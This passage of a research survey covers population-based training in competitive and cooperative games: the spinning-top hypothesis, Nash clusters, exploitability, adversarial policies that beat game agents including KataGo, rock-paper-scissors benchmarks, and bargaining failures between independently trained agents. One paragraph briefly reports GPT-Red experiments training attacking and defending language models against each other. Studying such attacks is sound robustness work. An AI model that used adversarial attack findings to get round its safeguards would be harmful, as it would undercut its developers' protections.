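To generalise from this example, Czarnecki and colleagues divide a game's policies into layers *L*₁, *L*₂ and so on, from strongest to weakest. Every policy in a stronger layer beats every policy in a weaker one:

*f*(*x*, *y*) > 0 if *x* is in *Lᵢ*, *y* is in *Lⱼ* and *i* < *j*

Every cycle is therefore contained within a single layer. The layers must also increase in size from the top down to the widest layer, *W*, and decrease below it. In the five-policy game, the layers are {A}, {R, P, S} and {Z}.

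Their Proposition 3 gives a population size that is large enough. It uses a stricter entry rule than the one above, under which a newcomer has to beat every member of the population. Let *m* be the size of the population and *T* the strongest layer that has a member in it. Training then reaches the top of the game if

*m* ≥ |*T*| when *T* is above the widest layer, or *m* ≥ |*W*| otherwise

where |*T*| is the number of policies in *T*. The proof is short. A newcomer has to beat the members from *T*, so it can't belong to a weaker layer. If it belongs to a stronger one, the population has improved. If it belongs to *T*, it must be a policy that the population doesn't already hold, and *T* contains only so many of those.

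The last step works only if the population keeps the members of *T* it has collected. Proposition 3 does not ensure this, because it allows the newcomer to replace any member. For example, in a population of R and two copies of Z where each newcomer replaces the strongest member, P can replace R, S can replace P and R can replace S, without end, even though the population is as large as the widest layer. Replacing the oldest member avoids this problem.

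Three places are enough for the five-policy game under this rule, but two would also be enough, because only A beats both R and P. In a game without cycles, every layer has one policy, so a population of one is enough, which is why self-play works there.

Few real games divide neatly into layers. Suppose we add to R, P and S a policy V, which beats R but loses to P and S. We can't put V in a layer below the other three because it beats R. Czarnecki and colleagues handle such cases with Nash clusters, the groups that Liu and colleagues use to decide which policy to drop from a population. The first cluster contains every policy used in a Nash equilibrium of the whole game, the second contains those used in an equilibrium of the game with only the remaining policies, and so on. Here, the equilibrium is to play R, P and S one third of the time each. V would earn −⅓ against that mixture, so it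 goes into a second cluster by itself.

An individual policy can lose to one from a weaker cluster, as R does to V. As a group, however, a stronger cluster never does worse than break even with a weaker one, if each side mixes its policies as well as it can. This leads to Theorem 3. Let *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on be the clusters from strongest to weakest, and let *x* be a newcomer:

if the population contains all of *Cᵢ*, and *x* beats every member, then *x* is in some *Cⱼ* with *j* < *i*

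Once a population contains a whole cluster, only policies from stronger clusters can be added to it. If *x* came from a weaker cluster, that cluster would contain a policy that beats every mixture of *Cᵢ*, which contradicts the ordering of the clusters. *x* can't come from *Cᵢ* itself either, because *x* would then have to beat itself.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a suitable newcomer exists. For example, V could be replaced with three policies that form a cycle among themselves, where each beats a different one of R, P and S and loses to the other two. If the population consists of these three policies, R, P and S each lose to one member, so none can enter and training stops too early. Requiring newcomers only to win on average would solve this, since R, P and S each beat two of the three members. But the theorem's guarantee would no longer hold. A population of R, P, S and a second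 R, for example, would admit another P, which is no improvement.

### What a population has to cover

The middle of a real game can be very wide. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go, on the full 19-by-19 board, contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 policies, a number with 302 digits. In their construction, each player fills the 180 points of one half of the board, and the order of the stones encodes an identity number of about 1,000 bits. Once both players know both numbers, they look up the winner in a shared table, and the loser resigns. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including one gigantic cycle.

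The same argument applies to any game in which players can exchange information before the result is settled. In tic-tac-toe, each player can send 5.58 bits, enough for any pattern among 47 policies. In a ten-minute game of StarCraft or Quake, at 60 actions a second, each player can send at least 36,000 bits. Players can't send any in rock-paper-scissors, because the first move ends the game.

No one plays Go like this, and a policy that resigns because a table requires it is weak. This helps explain how training can succeed despite such cycles. A population that starts from reasonable play is already above most of them, and under Theorem 3 it needs to cover only one cluster of styles near its current strength. If the hypothesis is right, the clusters above the middle get smaller as strength increases, so a population needs fewer styles as it improves.

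Czarnecki and colleagues infer that the more designers build into an agent, the less elaborate its co-players need to be. Imitating people or searching ahead through possible moves starts the first agents higher up the spinning top, where there are fewer styles of play to cover. AlphaStar's heavy dependence on human games fits this account. Czarnecki and colleagues also warn against encouraging agents to lose to selected opponents for variety, because there are too many ways to lose and the other agents learn nothing from most of them.

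The lesson also helps explain some results from 2026. *FootsiesGym* describes a fighting-game benchmark for two-player zero-sum play. One of its training methods plays 80% of games against the current policy and the rest against a limited store of earlier versions, favoring those the agent tends to lose to. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) found that training for this card game worked slightly better against the current policy than against a pool of past versions. The paper attributes this to past versions diluting what the agent can learn from each game, but allows that they might help in a longer training run.

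Liu and colleagues found in Leduc poker that a population that was too small lost important policies, while one that was too large left too few training games for each opponent. Proposition 3 sets no upper limit on population size because it assumes that training always finds a newcomer that qualifies, however many opponents there are. Play also became considerably more exploitable when the system discarded policies at random instead of using Nash clusters.

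The theory explains why populations of limited size can work, but it doesn't give designers the size to train for a particular game. They would need to know the size of the widest layer. Finding that would take a search through the whole game tree, and anyone who could do that could simply compute the best play.

### Tests on sampled agents

Czarnecki and colleagues tested the hypothesis on nine games: tic-tac-toe, a version of it in which making a line loses, Connect Four, Hex on a small board, Go and Quoridor on two small board sizes each, and StarCraft II. For every game except StarCraft, they generated agents that search ahead to different depths and otherwise move at random, varying the random seed to get up to 50 agents of each kind. They added agents that search for ways to lose, to include the bottom of the spinning top. After removing duplicates, they had about 1,000 agents per game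 and played them all against one another.

All nine games showed the expected shape. On the 3-by-3 Go board, Nash clusters were largest at middling strength and shrank towards both ends. Even the strongest cluster held more than one policy.

The researchers then simulated training within these tables of results. They started with the weakest agents and used the rule from the five-policy example, in which the weakest agent that beats the population on average replaces the oldest member. Small populations cycled in every game. Larger ones became stronger before getting stuck, and above a critical size, which depended on the game, training reached the strongest agents in almost all experiments. This supports the idea that population size matters, but no agent learned anything in the simulation, because each new agent came from a ready-made list that a real training run doesn't have.

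The spinning-top shape in the StarCraft data may also partly reflect which agents were sampled. The data came from the AlphaStar league, where every new agent had trained to beat earlier ones. The first agents therefore lost to almost everyone, as if they had been trying to lose, which produced the narrow bottom of the spinning top. Czarnecki and colleagues expect that StarCraft would look more like a cone with a fairer sample of weak agents.

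The researchers' own model of a random game of skill gives each policy a strength drawn from a bell curve, then adds a random bonus or penalty for each pairing. This also produces a spinning top. Most policies have average strength, so cycles form in the middle, where there are enough similar policies. A wide middle in a sample may partly reflect how many agents of each strength the researchers happened to include.

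The paper also analyzes tic-tac-toe without sampling. It restricts players to policies that search a certain number of moves ahead and calculates how long a cycle its message-passing argument can still guarantee. The guaranteed length falls rapidly as the search gets deeper, as the hypothesis predicts. However, this length is a lower bound, and longer cycles of another kind could still exist among strong players.

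### Games without the shape

Some zero-sum games don't have this structure, and population training can fail in them. In the Disc game, each policy is a point on a disc and beats the points up to half a turn clockwise from it, like rock-paper-scissors with a continuous range of options. Czarnecki and colleagues found that training kept cycling at every population size. For any new policy, the average result against the population depends only on the average position of the population's points. Unless that position is exactly at the centre, about half of all policies beat the population on average, but none of them brings training closer to a strongest policy because the game doesn't have one.

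In Blotto, the problem is instead that the clusters grow with strength, so a population would need more styles as it improved. Two players each divide ten units among five fields, which gives about 1,000 policies. A player's score is the number of fields where they have more units minus the number where they have fewer. The fields are interchangeable, so any good allocation is equally good with the fields in another order, but a player who always uses the same order is easy to beat. Stronger play therefore requires randomizing over more allocations. Kuhn poker, a simplified poker game with three cards, showed a similar pattern.

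Czarnecki and colleagues point out that Blotto and the Disc game were useful to theorists rather than fun to play, and that people rarely play pure rock-paper-scissors as a test of skill. This is a fair defence of the hypothesis as a claim about popular games, but it also narrows what the hypothesis can support. People keep playing games that reward practice and allow variety, so we can learn little from those games about situations that nobody selected for these qualities.

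### Evidence from human games

Records of human games avoid the problem of artificial agents. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* used over one billion games from the online servers Lichess and FICS. It measured cycles by the size of Nash clusters and by counting rock-paper-scissors triples, and found a spinning-top shape. The most cyclic levels also tended to be those where players had trouble raising their rating. *JiangJun* (2023) grouped players of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, by rating and found the same shape in their game records.

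But chance can also produce cycles in such data. If three equally good players each play the others once, without draws, there are eight equally likely sets of results. Two of the eight are cycles, so about a quarter of such triples would look like rock-paper-scissors even if the players did not differ in style. Only repeated games between the same players can show whether a cycle is real.

Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, examined how results change with the number of games each pair of players has played. Czarnecki and Gidel had both worked on the spinning-top hypothesis. The method splits a table of win rates into parts, each either fully transitive or a single cycle, and examines the largest. The chess data covered 4.7 million Lichess games by players rated above 2,400 against opponents rated above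 2,200. Among pairs who had met more than 80 times, the largest part was fully transitive. In StarCraft tournament data, the largest part was less clearly transitive, even among pairs with more than 200 games.

This doesn't contradict the hypothesis, which predicts few cycles among elite players, and the smaller parts of the table could still contain cycles. But it suggests that some cycles in the larger chess study may be noise. The best check would use data on many mid-level players who have played each other many times. Such data is hard to find because amateurs face the same opponents online less often than elite players do.

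### Why most of the evidence comes from competitive games

In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give unambiguous scoring as a reason for training language models on two-player zero-sum games. The game's own code works out who won, so researchers don't need a person or another model to judge the result. Games also provide unlimited training data, and in self-play the opponent improves along with the learner. The researchers had a language model write 26 new games, each built on one of three templates. One template is for negotiation over resources in which neither side knows the other's valuations. Such a negotiation would normally be mixed-motive, since both sides can gain from a deal, but the template scores every game as a win for one side and a loss for the other, or as a draw.

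Competitive games also have ratings for human players, which DeepMind used to measure AlphaStar. But ratings can rank players in the wrong order when their styles differ. Suppose Ann beats both Bob and Cat 51% of the time, while Bob beats Cat 99% of the time. There is no cycle, and Ann is the strongest because she has the edge over both. If all pairs play equally often, the Elo system still rates Bob above Ann, because his large margin over Cat raises his total score. Bertrand and colleagues correct for this by giving each player a second number that measures how consistently they beat weaker players and lose to stronger ones.

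Two-player zero-sum games have a further yardstick that needs no human players, called exploitability. It is the average amount that the two players could gain by switching to a best response:

exploitability = ½ × (player 1's possible gain + player 2's possible gain)

*Virtual Double Oracle* (2026) notes that exploitability is zero exactly when the players are in a Nash equilibrium. If both players always choose Paper in rock-paper-scissors, each could gain 1 by switching to Scissors, so exploitability is 1.

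*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to whole populations. A population's exploitability is the lowest exploitability that any mixture of its members can achieve. With only Rock and Paper, the best mixture is one third Rock and two thirds Paper, which loses ⅓ on average to a best response. The equilibrium of the payoff table for Rock and Paper alone is to play Paper every time, which loses 1 to Scissors. A method that uses only this table can therefore misjudge how exploitable its population is.

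Zhang and colleagues prove that every version of PSRO that chooses its training mixture from the table alone does badly in some zero-sum games. For each version and any number *N*, there is such a game with *N* policies in which that version either never reaches equilibrium or has to collect every policy first. In some of these games, the equilibrium uses only a few policies, and a rule with access to the whole game would find it quickly. The researchers constructed the games to defeat particular rules, so the result is not evidence about chess or StarCraft. But it shows that being zero-sum isn't enough to make small populations work. The game also needs some further structure, such as the narrowing top that Czarnecki and colleagues propose.

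Exploitability is harder to use in games with more than two players. Liu and colleagues could calculate it for two-player Goofspiel, but the three-player version required too much computation, so they compared methods there by a skill rating.

In games of skill, researchers can measure diversity directly from a table of wins, as they do with the effective-diversity measure. They can't do this when players share a reward, and they also have no ranking by strength to guide training.

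Recent work still relies on these conveniences. The new algorithms in *Virtual Double Oracle* and in the paper by Zhang and colleagues are for two-player zero-sum games. All 29 families of games in *GAMESMITH* and the benchmark in *FootsiesGym* (2026) are also two-player and zero-sum. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) evolves varied solutions for two opposing sides. It describes its method as more general than a rival because it can handle any adversarial problem, though so far only with two opponents.

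One exception is *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026), which trains an agent to influence how its co-players learn, using a population in which self-play makes up 40% of training. Its games include the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt. In Stag Hunt, two players do best by hunting together, but each can get a smaller, safer reward alone. In self-play, the agent learned to cooperate in both games.

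## How well the methods hold up in competitive games

The spinning-top account explains how training against a population can produce strong policies. But an agent that beats nearly everyone can still lose to an opponent that has learned only to beat that agent. This matters to designers whose agents will play with strangers, some of whom may have reason to look for weaknesses.

### Training an opponent to beat one agent

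In the standard test, researchers freeze the focal agent so that it stops learning, train a new agent, called an adversary, solely to beat it, and measure how often the adversary wins. Because the focal agent no longer changes, the adversary can treat it as part of the environment and learn by ordinary reinforcement learning. Training the adversary requires many games against the focal agent, but no access to its internals.

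An adversary can't do better than a best response, so:

adversary's average payoff ≤ best response's average payoff

In a symmetric zero-sum game, the right-hand side is the focal agent's exploitability. An adversary that beats the agent therefore proves that it has a weakness, but one that loses may only have been poorly trained. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested each of six defended agents against 432 attackers with different training settings. The settings that worked against one defence often failed against the others, so a few failed attacks can make an agent look more robust than it is. These attackers distorted what a single agent observed instead of playing a game with it.

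In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested simulated robots that compete in games such as sumo wrestling and penalty shoot-outs by training adversaries against them. The robots had trained for at least 680 million time steps against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents, much as in fictitious play. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as long, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

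In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. The normal blocker won 47% of games, while an adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without any contact. Odd behaviour alone didn't have this effect, since blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games.

When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of its games against the adversary but now lost 78% against the normal blocker. Whether the runner plays better with or without seeing the blocker therefore depends on the opponent, even in a game that looks like a plain test of skill.

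The attack was less successful in other games. Three humanoid sumo wrestlers faced adversaries that knelt in the middle of the ring. One wrestler fell over in 88% of its games, but the adversaries won only 62% and 45% of games against the other two, fewer than ordinary opponents did. Adversaries did worse still with four-legged robots, perhaps because an opponent's body makes up a smaller part of what these robots observe.

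Gleave and colleagues then retrained the runner against a mixture of the adversary and the normal blocker. This cut the adversary's win rate to around 10% but raised the normal blocker's to 57%. When they repeated the attack on the retrained runner, the new adversary won at least as often as the first one had, this time by lying down and tripping the runner. They suggested that a growing pool of opponents might give better protection.

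### Population training as a defence

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tested a simpler version of this idea. They trained a main agent against *n* opponents that differed only in their random seeds. They alternated between training the opponents against a frozen main agent and training the main agent against all the frozen opponents. Despite the paper's title, this is population play without the copying and tuning of strict PBT. Every agent trained for 25 million steps, so the method required *n* + 1 times as much training as the main agent alone. They then froze the main agent and trained new adversaries against it for up to 50 million steps.

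One of the two games was a zero-sum version of Laser Tag, in which a player who is hit loses a point. Adversaries needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to get ahead of agents trained by self-play. This number generally rose with population size and almost doubled with 80 opponents.

Adversaries that kept training eventually beat the population-trained agents on average. Adversaries trained against self-play agents got worse after about 20 million steps, apparently because their own training was unstable, so the self-play agents looked more robust than the population-trained ones by the end of the test. The self-play agents' robustness also varied widely between training runs, while population training gave more consistent results.

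With 80 opponents, the designer used 81 times as much computation for training, while an attacker needed a little less than twice as much to mount an attack. This seems a small gain for so much extra computation. Czempin and Gleave reply that a company can limit how often outsiders play against its agent, and that more self-play would usually bring no benefit once an agent has stopped improving.

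The defence took much less computation in the other game, Simple Push. Two players compete to be closer to a target, but only one knows which of two landmarks it is. The other has to infer this from its opponent's movements. Training the less informed player against just two opponents protected it as well as training it against 16. Adversaries then had to train for at least as many steps as the player had before they got ahead.

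Czempin and Gleave suggest that Simple Push has only a few broad strategies, while Laser Tag allows more variation. If so, the size of the population a designer needs depends on how many distinct strategies it has to cover, as the spinning-top theory predicts. But two small games are not much evidence, and the attack worked in Simple Push only after the researchers added a channel for signals that did not affect the rewards.

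### Flaws in superhuman Go programs

Weak or half-trained agents might be easy to exploit just because they play badly. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) therefore tested an attack on KataGo, an open-source Go program that plays far better than any person. The adversary won more than 97% of games. It gets KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo wrongly treats as safe until it is too late to save. Human experts learned to beat KataGo the same way without a computer's help.

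The adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs, but the adversary is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. If Go divided neatly into layers, this cycle would put all three in the same layer. The looser grouping into Nash clusters allows such upsets.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined three defences. The first, which KataGo's developers had already adopted, starts a small share of self-play games from positions containing ring-shaped groups. The second was nine rounds of alternating training. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest adversary in 18% of its games, and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The third was a new Go program built with a transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's.

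Both defended versions of KataGo learned to beat the adversaries they had trained against. The researchers then trained new adversaries against all three programs. The table shows the results of the ring attacks at different search settings. "Visits" measure how much the program searches before each move, and KataGo needs only about 64 visits to play at a superhuman level.

| Defended program | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
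|---|---|---|
| KataGo with added positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with added positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo with added positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research institute FAR.AI. The researchers used a different adversary for the May 2024 figure, so the higher number doesn't mean that KataGo had become weaker.

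The defences did make attacks harder. Another new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the arms-race version, won 81% of games against that version at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits. All three programs still lost to variants of the ring attack that people handle easily. The December 2023 version of KataGo also had an unrelated weakness, which let an adversary win 91% of games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues tested no version later than May 2024, so KataGo may have improved since.

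The cause of the flaw remains uncertain. In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's developer suggested that KataGo's type of network learns a shortcut for judging whether a group is safe, and that ring-shaped groups are too rare in self-play to correct it. The transformer's failure counts against blaming the type of network. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play itself, because an agent that plays only against copies of itself has little reason to explore.

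This would be an argument for training with populations, but they didn't test such training. Their closest experiment was the arms race, which resembles a league with one main agent and one exploiter. They name PSRO as a promising alternative because it might discover strategies like the ring attack by itself.

KataGo could learn to resist any particular attack with fairly little computation. Finding enough different attacks to train on was harder, and the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as the defence. Developers of language models face a similar problem when they train attacking and defending models against each other. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) reports that in early experiments at OpenAI, an attacker facing a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks, and that using many defenders led to more varied attacks.

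### Earning more and losing less

An agent that is hard to exploit isn't necessarily good at beating weak opponents. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) measures the two abilities separately. Its benchmark is 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against each of 43 scripted bots, most from programming competitions held around 2000. Some of the bots are deliberately weak, including one that always plays Rock.

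The first score is the average return (rounds won minus rounds lost) over all the bots. The second is exploitability. Finding an exact best response takes a lot of computation, so the benchmark normally uses the largest average loss to any of the 43 bots instead.

The two scores can conflict. One bot plays Scissors 60% of the time and Rock and Paper 20% each. Always playing Rock against it earns about 400 over 1,000 rounds, while choosing at random earns about zero. But a player who always chooses Rock could lose all 1,000 rounds to an opponent who expects it and plays Paper. To do well on both scores, an agent has to detect patterns in its opponents' play without becoming predictable itself.

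| Player | Average return | Largest loss to a bot |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg, a competition winner | 288 | 4 |
| PopRL, trained on the bots and a learning copy | 258 | 11 |
| Iocainebot, a competition winner | 255 | 5 |
| Phasenbott, a competition bot | 232 | 112 |
| Chinchilla, a language model | 201 | 46 |
| Q-learning with ten rounds of memory | −1 | 9 |
| Uniformly random play | 0 | 9 |

Random play has zero exploitability, so the 9 in the last row is noise. The Q-learning agent, trained against another Q-learning agent, is almost as hard to exploit as random play and earns just as little. Phasenbott earns more than most bots but loses heavily to one of them. Chinchilla, now an old model, did well by predicting its opponent's next move, without any training on the game.

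Memory also increased one learning rule's return but made its largest loss worse. The rule earned 67 and lost at most 35 when it ignored the previous round. When it used a separate strategy for each possible outcome of the last two rounds, it earned 171 but lost as much as 155.

Among the trained agents, PopRL has the highest return and the best combined score (return minus largest loss), but it was tested against the same 43 bots it trained against. In a related experiment, a reinforcement-learning agent did much worse against bots it hadn't trained against. It earned about 220 on average after training on all 43 bots, but only 120 to 130 when Lanctot and colleagues trained it on 33 bots and tested it on the other ten. They repeated this with 50 different selections of bots, so an unlucky selection can't explain the drop.

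Testing only against a fixed set of bots also underestimates how exploitable an agent is. The researchers trained eight learning agents against each bot separately and recorded the most that any of them won. The average was 420, compared with 316 for the best opponent among the existing bots, so testing with the existing bots alone would have missed about a quarter of what the trained agents could exploit.

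### Policies written by a language model

*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same bots to test a version of PSRO in which a language model writes the policies. At each step, Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the rules and either the code of the current mixture of opponents or a summary of that code, then writes a program to beat that mixture. One version adds the model's first attempt directly to the population, another lets the model revise a losing program up to ten times, and a third uses AlphaEvolve, which evolves many programs in parallel.

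After 20 steps, the researchers tested the final mixture of programs against the 43 bots, which had played no part in training.

| How PSRO finds a new policy | Average return | Largest loss to a bot |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with revisions, shown opponents' code | 160 | 38 |
| Language model, first attempt, given a summary | 130 | 67 |
| Language model, first attempt, told nothing about opponents | 135 | 614 |
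| AlphaEvolve | 51 | 25 |
| Reinforcement learning with a neural network | −109 | 423 |

Without information about its opponents, the language model wrote programs that earned a good average but lost very heavily to one bot. AlphaEvolve had the smallest loss, but its results varied so much between runs that its lead over the version with revisions may be due to chance. AlphaEvolve also earned much less, which Hennes and colleagues attribute to PSRO itself, because weak policies lose their weight in the mixture and new policies get little practice at exploiting them.

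The last row shows that population training can do worse than random play on both scores, though it may be an unusually weak baseline. Lanctot and colleagues trained two agents against each other with the same learning algorithm and no population, and the best result was a return of 16 and a largest loss of 9.

The second game was Leduc poker, repeated for 100 hands so that players could learn one another's habits. The AlphaEvolve version averaged 49.3, compared with 39.8 for a near-equilibrium player and 13.3 for PSRO with neural networks. It did especially well against an opponent that always calls, because its programs learned to stop bluffing and raise only with strong hands.

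The programs were tested against only three opponents: the near-equilibrium player, one that always calls, and one that folds whenever it can. The largest loss, 4.4, was to the near-equilibrium player. That player never adapts to its opponent's mistakes, so an adversary trained against the programs might win considerably more. People can at least look for such mistakes directly by reading the programs' code.

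### Alpha-Kitten

In *ALPHA-KITTEN*, Ananda Kumar (2026) compares success inside and outside a league more directly. He trained agents to play a two-player version of Exploding Kittens, a card game with hidden hands and a lot of luck. Each agent played against a pool of fixed opponents and saved copies of itself. The fixed opponents' share of the pool shrank as new copies joined.

He tried five training recipes. In four of them, the agents first learned to imitate a set of "teachers", which were mostly agents trained earlier. The A-plus recipe also chose fixed opponents at least 40% of the time. Recipe A was identical but had no such minimum.

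The best 20 agents played one another in a playoff. They also faced four outside opponents: a random player, a rule-based bot, and the language models Qwen3-30B and Gemma-4-31B. All four did worst against A-plus.

| Recipe | Share of games against fixed opponents at end of training | Language models' average score | Win rate against random player | Win rate against rule-based bot | Average place in playoff |
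|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-plus: varied teachers, 40% minimum | 58–60% | 7.3% | 93.9% | 97.3% | 17.7 |
| A: varied teachers | not recorded | 14.8% | 89.7% | 95.4% | 14.0 |
| B-grpo: teachers from one algorithm | 30–31% | 11.6% | 89.6% | 93.2% | 5.4 |
| B-ppo: teachers from another algorithm | 28–31% | 13.0% | 85.9% | 91.0% | 18.0 |
| D: no teachers | 3% | 12.4% | 90.2% | 94.8% | 10.0 |

Ananda Kumar's explanation is that an agent that mostly plays its own copies becomes good at beating strong players that play as it does, and it meets such players in the playoff. Fixed opponents play in different ways and prepare it for unfamiliar players. This is plausible, but he notes that he didn't test it, for example by trying several minimum shares.

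The results give it only partial support. The share of fixed opponents doesn't explain the differences among the other recipes. D had almost no games against fixed opponents by the end, but it did better than B-ppo against the random player and the rule-based bot, and slightly better on average against the language models. A and A-plus differ only in the minimum share, so comparing them is a better test. The minimum lowered A-plus by less than four places in the playoff, so most of the gap between A-plus and B-grpo must have other causes. Each recipe also had only one run per learning algorithm, and the three A-plus agents in the playoff were saved at different points of the same run.

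A-plus had probably already practised against two of the outside opponents, the random player and the rule-based bot, because both were on the league's list of fixed opponents. The language models were new to the agents but played poorly. Qwen3-30B won exactly half its games against the random player, and Gemma-4-31B won 66%. A-plus may therefore have learned to beat weak players more reliably, which is useful but is weak evidence of how it would do against a strong unfamiliar opponent or a trained adversary.

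An agent can do well both in the playoff and against language models. The playoff champion, a B-grpo agent, won all 19 of its matches and beat the language models in 92.2% of games. The best A-plus agents beat them in 92.8%, a difference well within the margin of error.

Across the 20 agents, rank in the playoff was almost unrelated to rank against the language models, with a correlation of −0.12. The correlation may have been weakened because only strong agents qualified for the playoff. Even so, a league's own rankings measure only strength within its population, not robustness outside it.

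## Why the guarantee fails when interests partly align

KataGo lost to trained adversaries because its play was not an equilibrium. A Go program playing an equilibrium strategy would win at least half its games against any opponent if the two took turns moving first. When players' interests partly align, better training does not remove the problem, because even an exact equilibrium policy can do badly with a stranger.

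### What an equilibrium secures in a zero-sum game

Every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value *v*, the average payoff to player 1 when both sides play an equilibrium. An equilibrium policy for player 1 earns at least *v* on average against any opponent. If some policy for player 2 could push that average below *v*, player 2 would gain by switching to it, so the original pair of policies would not be an equilibrium.

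Policies from different equilibria can also be paired freely. Suppose one developer finds the equilibrium (*x*, *y*) and another finds (*x′*, *y′*), with player 1's policy listed first. If *x* plays against *y′*, *x* guarantees player 1 at least *v*, and *y′* limits player 1 to at most *v*. Player 1 therefore gets exactly *v*, and neither player can gain by switching, so (*x*, *y′*) is also an equilibrium.

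For example, if rock-paper-scissors had a fourth option, Stone, that worked exactly like Rock, one agent might play Rock a third of the time and never Stone, while another used Stone in place of Rock. The two agents would be playing different equilibria, but they would still break even on average against each other.

### Equilibria that don't mix

Both properties fail in the matching game. If player 1 follows the "both choose A" equilibrium and player 2 follows the "both choose B" equilibrium, both earn 0, and either could gain 1 by switching. An agent that always plays A follows an equilibrium policy, but that policy guarantees it only 0, because the other player may choose B.

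MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, call the possible loss vulnerability:

vulnerability = score with training partners − lowest score with the new co-players

An equilibrium policy in a two-player zero-sum game has a vulnerability of 0 with any new co-player. In the matching game, the agent that always plays A has a vulnerability of 1, its entire reward.

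The matching game has a third equilibrium, in which both players choose at random. A player who does this earns ½ with any partner and has no vulnerability, but gets only half the reward that a shared convention would bring. So in games like this, low vulnerability alone is not much of an achievement.

The agent lacks information about its partner. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, point out that unlimited computing power would not supply it. In their example, agents that learn to communicate from scratch would almost certainly not arrive at English, so they would be poor partners for English speakers however long they trained.

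### Bargaining between conventions

Players in the matching game don't care which convention they follow, as long as it is the same one. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, study the harder case in which they do care. In a bargaining problem, there are several equilibria that can't be improved for one player without harming another, and the players prefer different ones. An example is this version of a game called Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people choose a concert and want to go together:

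| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

There are good arguments for each concert. Bach gives the higher total, 5 rather than 4. Stravinsky gives equal shares and is better for the player who would otherwise be worse off. The players could also choose between the concerts by tossing a coin that both can see, which gives them 3 and 1.5 on average. The coin toss maximises the product of their payoffs, a criterion John Nash proposed for bargaining.

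Two developers might each pick a reasonable criterion, train an agent to follow it, and find that the agents can't cooperate. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. It doesn't arise in every bargaining problem. If the payoffs were 3, 2 for Bach and 2, 3 for Stravinsky, tossing a coin to choose between them would be best under any impartial criterion. Similarly, no impartial criterion would favour an equilibrium with payoffs of 1, 11 over one with payoffs of 15, 10.

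The researchers trained agents on a repeated version of the game with two algorithms known to produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In one, called LOLA, each learner takes into account how its own changes will affect what the other learns. The other is an elaborate form of tit-for-tat. It trains a cooperative policy that follows a chosen criterion and a separate punishment policy, and it switches to punishment when it detects a defection. An earlier working draft, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, gives the average payoffs per round:

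| Agents | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA, same training run | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| LOLA, different runs | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| Tit-for-tat variant, different runs, both maximising the total | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Tit-for-tat variant, different runs, both averse to inequality | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Tit-for-tat variant, one of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LOLA agents lost about half their combined payoff when they played agents from other runs. Some runs had settled on Bach, some on Stravinsky and some on alternating between them. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, LOLA agents from different runs all cooperated, so testing only that game would not have revealed the problem. The result in the last row is worse still, although both agents were well trained and neither was selfish.

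More flexible agents can avoid this failure, but flexibility has a drawback. In one scheme, each agent announces which criteria it will accept, and the pair randomly picks one that both accept. If there is none, each agent follows its own preferred criterion.

| | Total only | Equality only | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total only** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Equality only** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
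| **Either** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

In the matching game, an agent never loses anything by accepting either convention. Here, when the partner is flexible, player 1 can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by insisting on the total, and player 2 can raise its payoff from 1.5 to 2 by insisting on equality. If both insist, both get nothing. Stastny and colleagues conclude that flexibility lets an agent cooperate with more kinds of stranger but also makes it easier to exploit.

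The published paper tests a version without announcements. When an agent sees its partner following a different criterion from the agent's own list, it chooses again at random from that list. It punishes only real defection. Cooperation failed only between agents whose lists shared no criteria. But the method assumes that each agent knows the other's rewards exactly, which would rarely be true of strangers.

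### Winning matches and earning rewards

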